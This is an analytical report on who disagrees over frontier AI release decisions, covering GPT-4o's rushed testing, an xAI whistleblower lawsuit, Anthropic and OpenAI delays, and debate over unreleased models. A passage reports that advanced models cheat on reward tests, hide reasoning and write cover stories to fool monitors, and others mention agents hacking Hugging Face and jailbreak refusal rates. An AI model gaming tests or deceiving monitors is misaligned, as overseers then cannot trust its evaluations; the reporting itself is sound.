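Release disputes are probably not mostly between lawyers and engineers. In several of the best-known ones, safety staff argued with executives or engineering managers about testing time, safeguards or whether to build a model at all. Lawyers are more often involved in arguments about what employees write down and what outsiders learn. Even the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which concerned a lawyer's opinion, was between OpenAI's chief technology officer and its chief executive.

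### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the date and that safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The tests took one week, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

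Other safety staff disagreed. A representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, said a week had been enough, though the schedule was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published almost three months after the launch, rated the persuasion risk as medium, and the company's framework allowed the release of models at that level. More time might therefore have led to the same decision, but the leaders who chose the launch date couldn't have known that.

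No lawyer is known to have taken part in the argument over the schedule, but lawyers had to deal with it later. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google's competing announcement. The tests that the Post described covered catastrophic dangers, not self-harm, so another month of them might not have helped Adam. But a hurried test is hard to defend in front of a jury, so in-house counsel would have had good reason to support the testers if consulted in 2024.

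### Devin Kim and Jimmy Ba

The allegations in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) describe a dispute between an engineer and an engineering manager. Devin Kim, the engineer, joined xAI in April 2024. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, became his supervisor that December and fired him in September 2025. In June 2026, Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, for retaliation.

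Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that AI "will kill us all anyway". In July 2025, according to the complaint, Ba resisted guardrails for the upcoming Grok 4 model against the advice of Kim and others. Kim also alleges that in August Ba misrepresented another model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that EU law required, and that Musk had to intervene. Grok Code 1 is probably the coding model that exceeded xAI's published limit on lying.

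Kim's complaint gives a mixed account of Musk's role. Kim says Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, but Ba disregarded his directives. If so, the chief executive was on the safety staff's side, and the obstacle was Ba, one level below him. But Kim also links Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to clumsy instructions meant to correct the model's supposed bias, and notes that Musk wanted models that rejected anything he considered "woke". Kim says he asked Musk to reinstate him on the night he was fired and got no reply.

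xAI's lawyers appear in the complaint only as an audience. In August 2025 Kim sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination by Grok, and he presented his findings to Lily Lim, then the head of legal. The complaint doesn't mention any response from her. He had raised his fears about bombs and bioweapons mainly with Ba, other technical staff and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. It makes sense that the discrimination report was the one that went to the lawyers, since discrimination is a familiar legal risk and a chatbot's help with anthrax is not.

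Kim also briefed Musk on September 12. According to the complaint, Musk said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models, and Ba couldn't. Three days later, shortly before a planned presentation to the company's leaders, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Hendrycks objected by phone.

These are one side's allegations. Hendrycks could confirm some of them, but he isn't independent because he founded the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No later response from xAI and no ruling is publicly known.

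Kim's lawyers also have a reason to make the dispute sound more like one about the law than it may have been at the time, because California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. An engineer who told his manager that a model needed harder bioweapons tests has a much better case if he can show that he thought the company was breaking weapons laws, and the complaint cites one such law.

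### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Sometimes the cautious side wins, or nobody opposes it. In February 2025 five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for the worst things a model could do, received results from a controlled trial indicating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling an investigation by Time, the five studied the data for hours. They still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

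Nobody in this account wanted to launch on time, and it doesn't identify who made the decision or mention a lawyer. Logan Graham, who leads the team, recalled the episode for a profile of Anthropic, and a story about caution makes the company look good. The profile may have left out objections, such as complaints from sales staff. However, a ten-day delay is plausible without any conflict, because the testers didn't know what their own results meant.

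Their concern was reasonable. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

A company can also release a model to a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to more than 40 organisations instead of the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). When it released a safer version in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, called the company "deliberately more conservative". Product managers are usually expected to favour a launch, so her remark suggests that a job title doesn't always predict which side someone takes, although she was speaking for the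 company on launch day.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra, its next major model, were more disruptive. On August 7, 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

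OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex despite uncertainty about its autonomy, but six months later, in August, it treated doubt as a reason to slow down. In between, the Hugging Face hack had led to a two-week pause in some training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference earlier in the week of the announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The finding about Astra therefore extended a slowdown that had begun for another reason.

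OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, but judged the safeguards good enough for release. In tests with attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it failed to refuse fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. Engineers argue about questions like whether that is enough, because a model that is better at hacking could do more damage each time it fails to refuse. OpenAI's other safeguards should catch some of those failures, and the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month.

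OpenAI's announcements don't identify who made these decisions, though under the Preparedness Framework the company's leadership would make them. The public explanations came from Altman and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, who briefed reporters on the Critical rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI now has a clearer procedure for smaller decisions. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This corrects part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face hack, when staff let a suspicious test continue. The alert doesn't go to lawyers, and 30 minutes would rarely be long enough to get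 legal advice.

Staff pressure may have contributed to the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. He was speaking as an outsider, but several safety leaders had recently left. Researchers who are hard to replace can influence a release even without a vote on any committee, and few lawyers have the same leverage.

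Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models that month, arguing in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies disagreed partly about the technical question of what the safeguards could do. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to avoid delays.

### Models that staff don't want released

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies should release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. One of the models, a research version of Claude, had recently produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

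The researchers worry about testing as well as power. Capable models can learn to cheat on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the systems that monitor them. A good test result is then much less reassuring, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. The GPT-4o testers lacked time, but more time alone wouldn't fix this problem.

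The researchers don't agree on what to do. Some think they can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third idea is to keep the best models inside the company and sell products built with them. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

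Some employees fear executives will put profits first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. Yet both chief executives have publicly supported slowing down. The disagreement seems to be about whether they will slow down when that means giving up a launch. Mills reported no final decision at either company and did not describe lawyers as taking part.

Two dozen sources are a lot for anonymous reporting, and the companies didn't deny in their answers that the debate exists. But some of the sources work outside the companies, and the companies employ thousands of people, so "many" could mean a majority of safety researchers or a small fraction. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a reporter than people who aren't.

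A model kept internal has no launch date, but it still carries risk. Anthropic disclosed in August that staff were using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A lawyer who thought only about liability might prefer this, because an internal model can't give customers bad advice. But Hugging Face could have a claim over the agents that hacked it, even though it wasn't a customer.

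### Sorting the disputes

The government can also overrule everyone in a company. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic restored limited access to Mythos after working with the Commerce Department. Lawyers, engineers and government affairs staff probably disagreed much less once they all had to satisfy the same official.

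The table groups these cases with disputes from earlier in the report, according to what the company had to decide.

| Decision | Case | Who disagreed | Who decided | Lawyers' known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long to test | GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff and leaders, with safety staff divided | OpenAI's leaders | None |
| Which tests and safeguards to apply | Grok 4 and Grok Code 1, 2025 (alleged) | Kim and others against Ba | Ba, until Musk intervened over Grok Code 1 | None in the releases; Kim later sent them a report |
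| Whether a review was necessary | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati and Altman | Murati, who made sure of a review | Their opinion was the subject of the dispute |
| Whether to delay | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Nobody, as far as is known | Not public | None |
| Whether to slow development | Astra, 2026 | No open conflict known, but researchers were worried | OpenAI, with no individual named | None |
| Whether to release or train at all | Internal models, 2026 | Researchers against executives and one another | No decision reported | None |
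| When customers get access | GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The White House and the labs | The White House, in effect | None reported |
| Whether to tell the police | Tumbler Ridge, 2025 | Employees and, on some accounts, leaders | Disputed | Unknown in this case, but they helped set later criteria |
| What executives see | Instagram slides, 2023 | Researchers and lawyers | Lawyers, who edited the slides | Central |
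| What outsiders see | Shane Jones's letter, 2023 | An engineer and the legal department | The legal department, by Jones's account | Central, but second-hand |

Lawyers are most prominent in the last two rows, which concern records and outside speech. They also took part in Google's review of research papers, OpenAI's exit agreements and its subpoenas to nonprofits. Each of these involved editing a document, enforcing a contract or answering an opponent, which is work that companies routinely give to lawyers. Setting a launch date isn't obviously lawyers' work, and neither is deciding whether a trial with an unclear result means that a model can help a terrorist.

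The table can't show how common each kind of dispute is, since several cases were chosen because the conflict was between groups other than lawyers and engineers. A table of copyright disputes would have lawyers in every row. These cases are still enough to reject the idea that lawyers and engineers are the natural opponents in a release decision, because safety staff have had at least as much trouble with the people who set their deadlines as with lawyers.

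### Absent from the record or from the room?

Accounts of four of these cases (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Astra and the internal models) mention no lawyer in the decision. This is weaker evidence that lawyers weren't involved than it looks, because accounts may leave them out. Suppose lawyers take part in 60% of release disputes, but published accounts mention them in only a quarter of those. Then 15% of accounts would mention a lawyer, and four in a row would omit lawyers about half the time. If accounts mentioned lawyers in three quarters of the disputes they took part in, four omissions in a row would happen only about 9% of the time and would be much stronger evidence that lawyers weren't involved.

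Press accounts of release disputes are likely to mention lawyers less often than engineers, because reporters hear mostly from technical staff, who describe the arguments they were in, while lawyers usually have to keep quiet. An engineer also may not know that a lawyer advised an executive on the launch.

There are good reasons to think lawyers had at least some involvement in Astra's release. California penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI was preparing for a public offering, so its lawyers very probably read the announcements. The company's judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" closely follows the wording of the Preparedness Framework, and a lawyer would check for that kind of match, though a researcher who knew the framework could also have written the phrase. Even if lawyers approved the announcements, that would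 not show that they made the release decision.

In other cases, it is more plausible that no lawyers were involved. Five red-teamers trying to interpret a biology trial in a hotel room didn't need legal advice, though whoever then delayed the launch may have consulted a lawyer.

Lawsuits over GPT-4o could answer the question for that model if they reach discovery. OpenAI might withhold emails containing legal advice about the launch date, but its privilege log would normally list who sent and received them. The plaintiffs could then learn that a lawyer took part in the discussion without learning what the lawyer advised.
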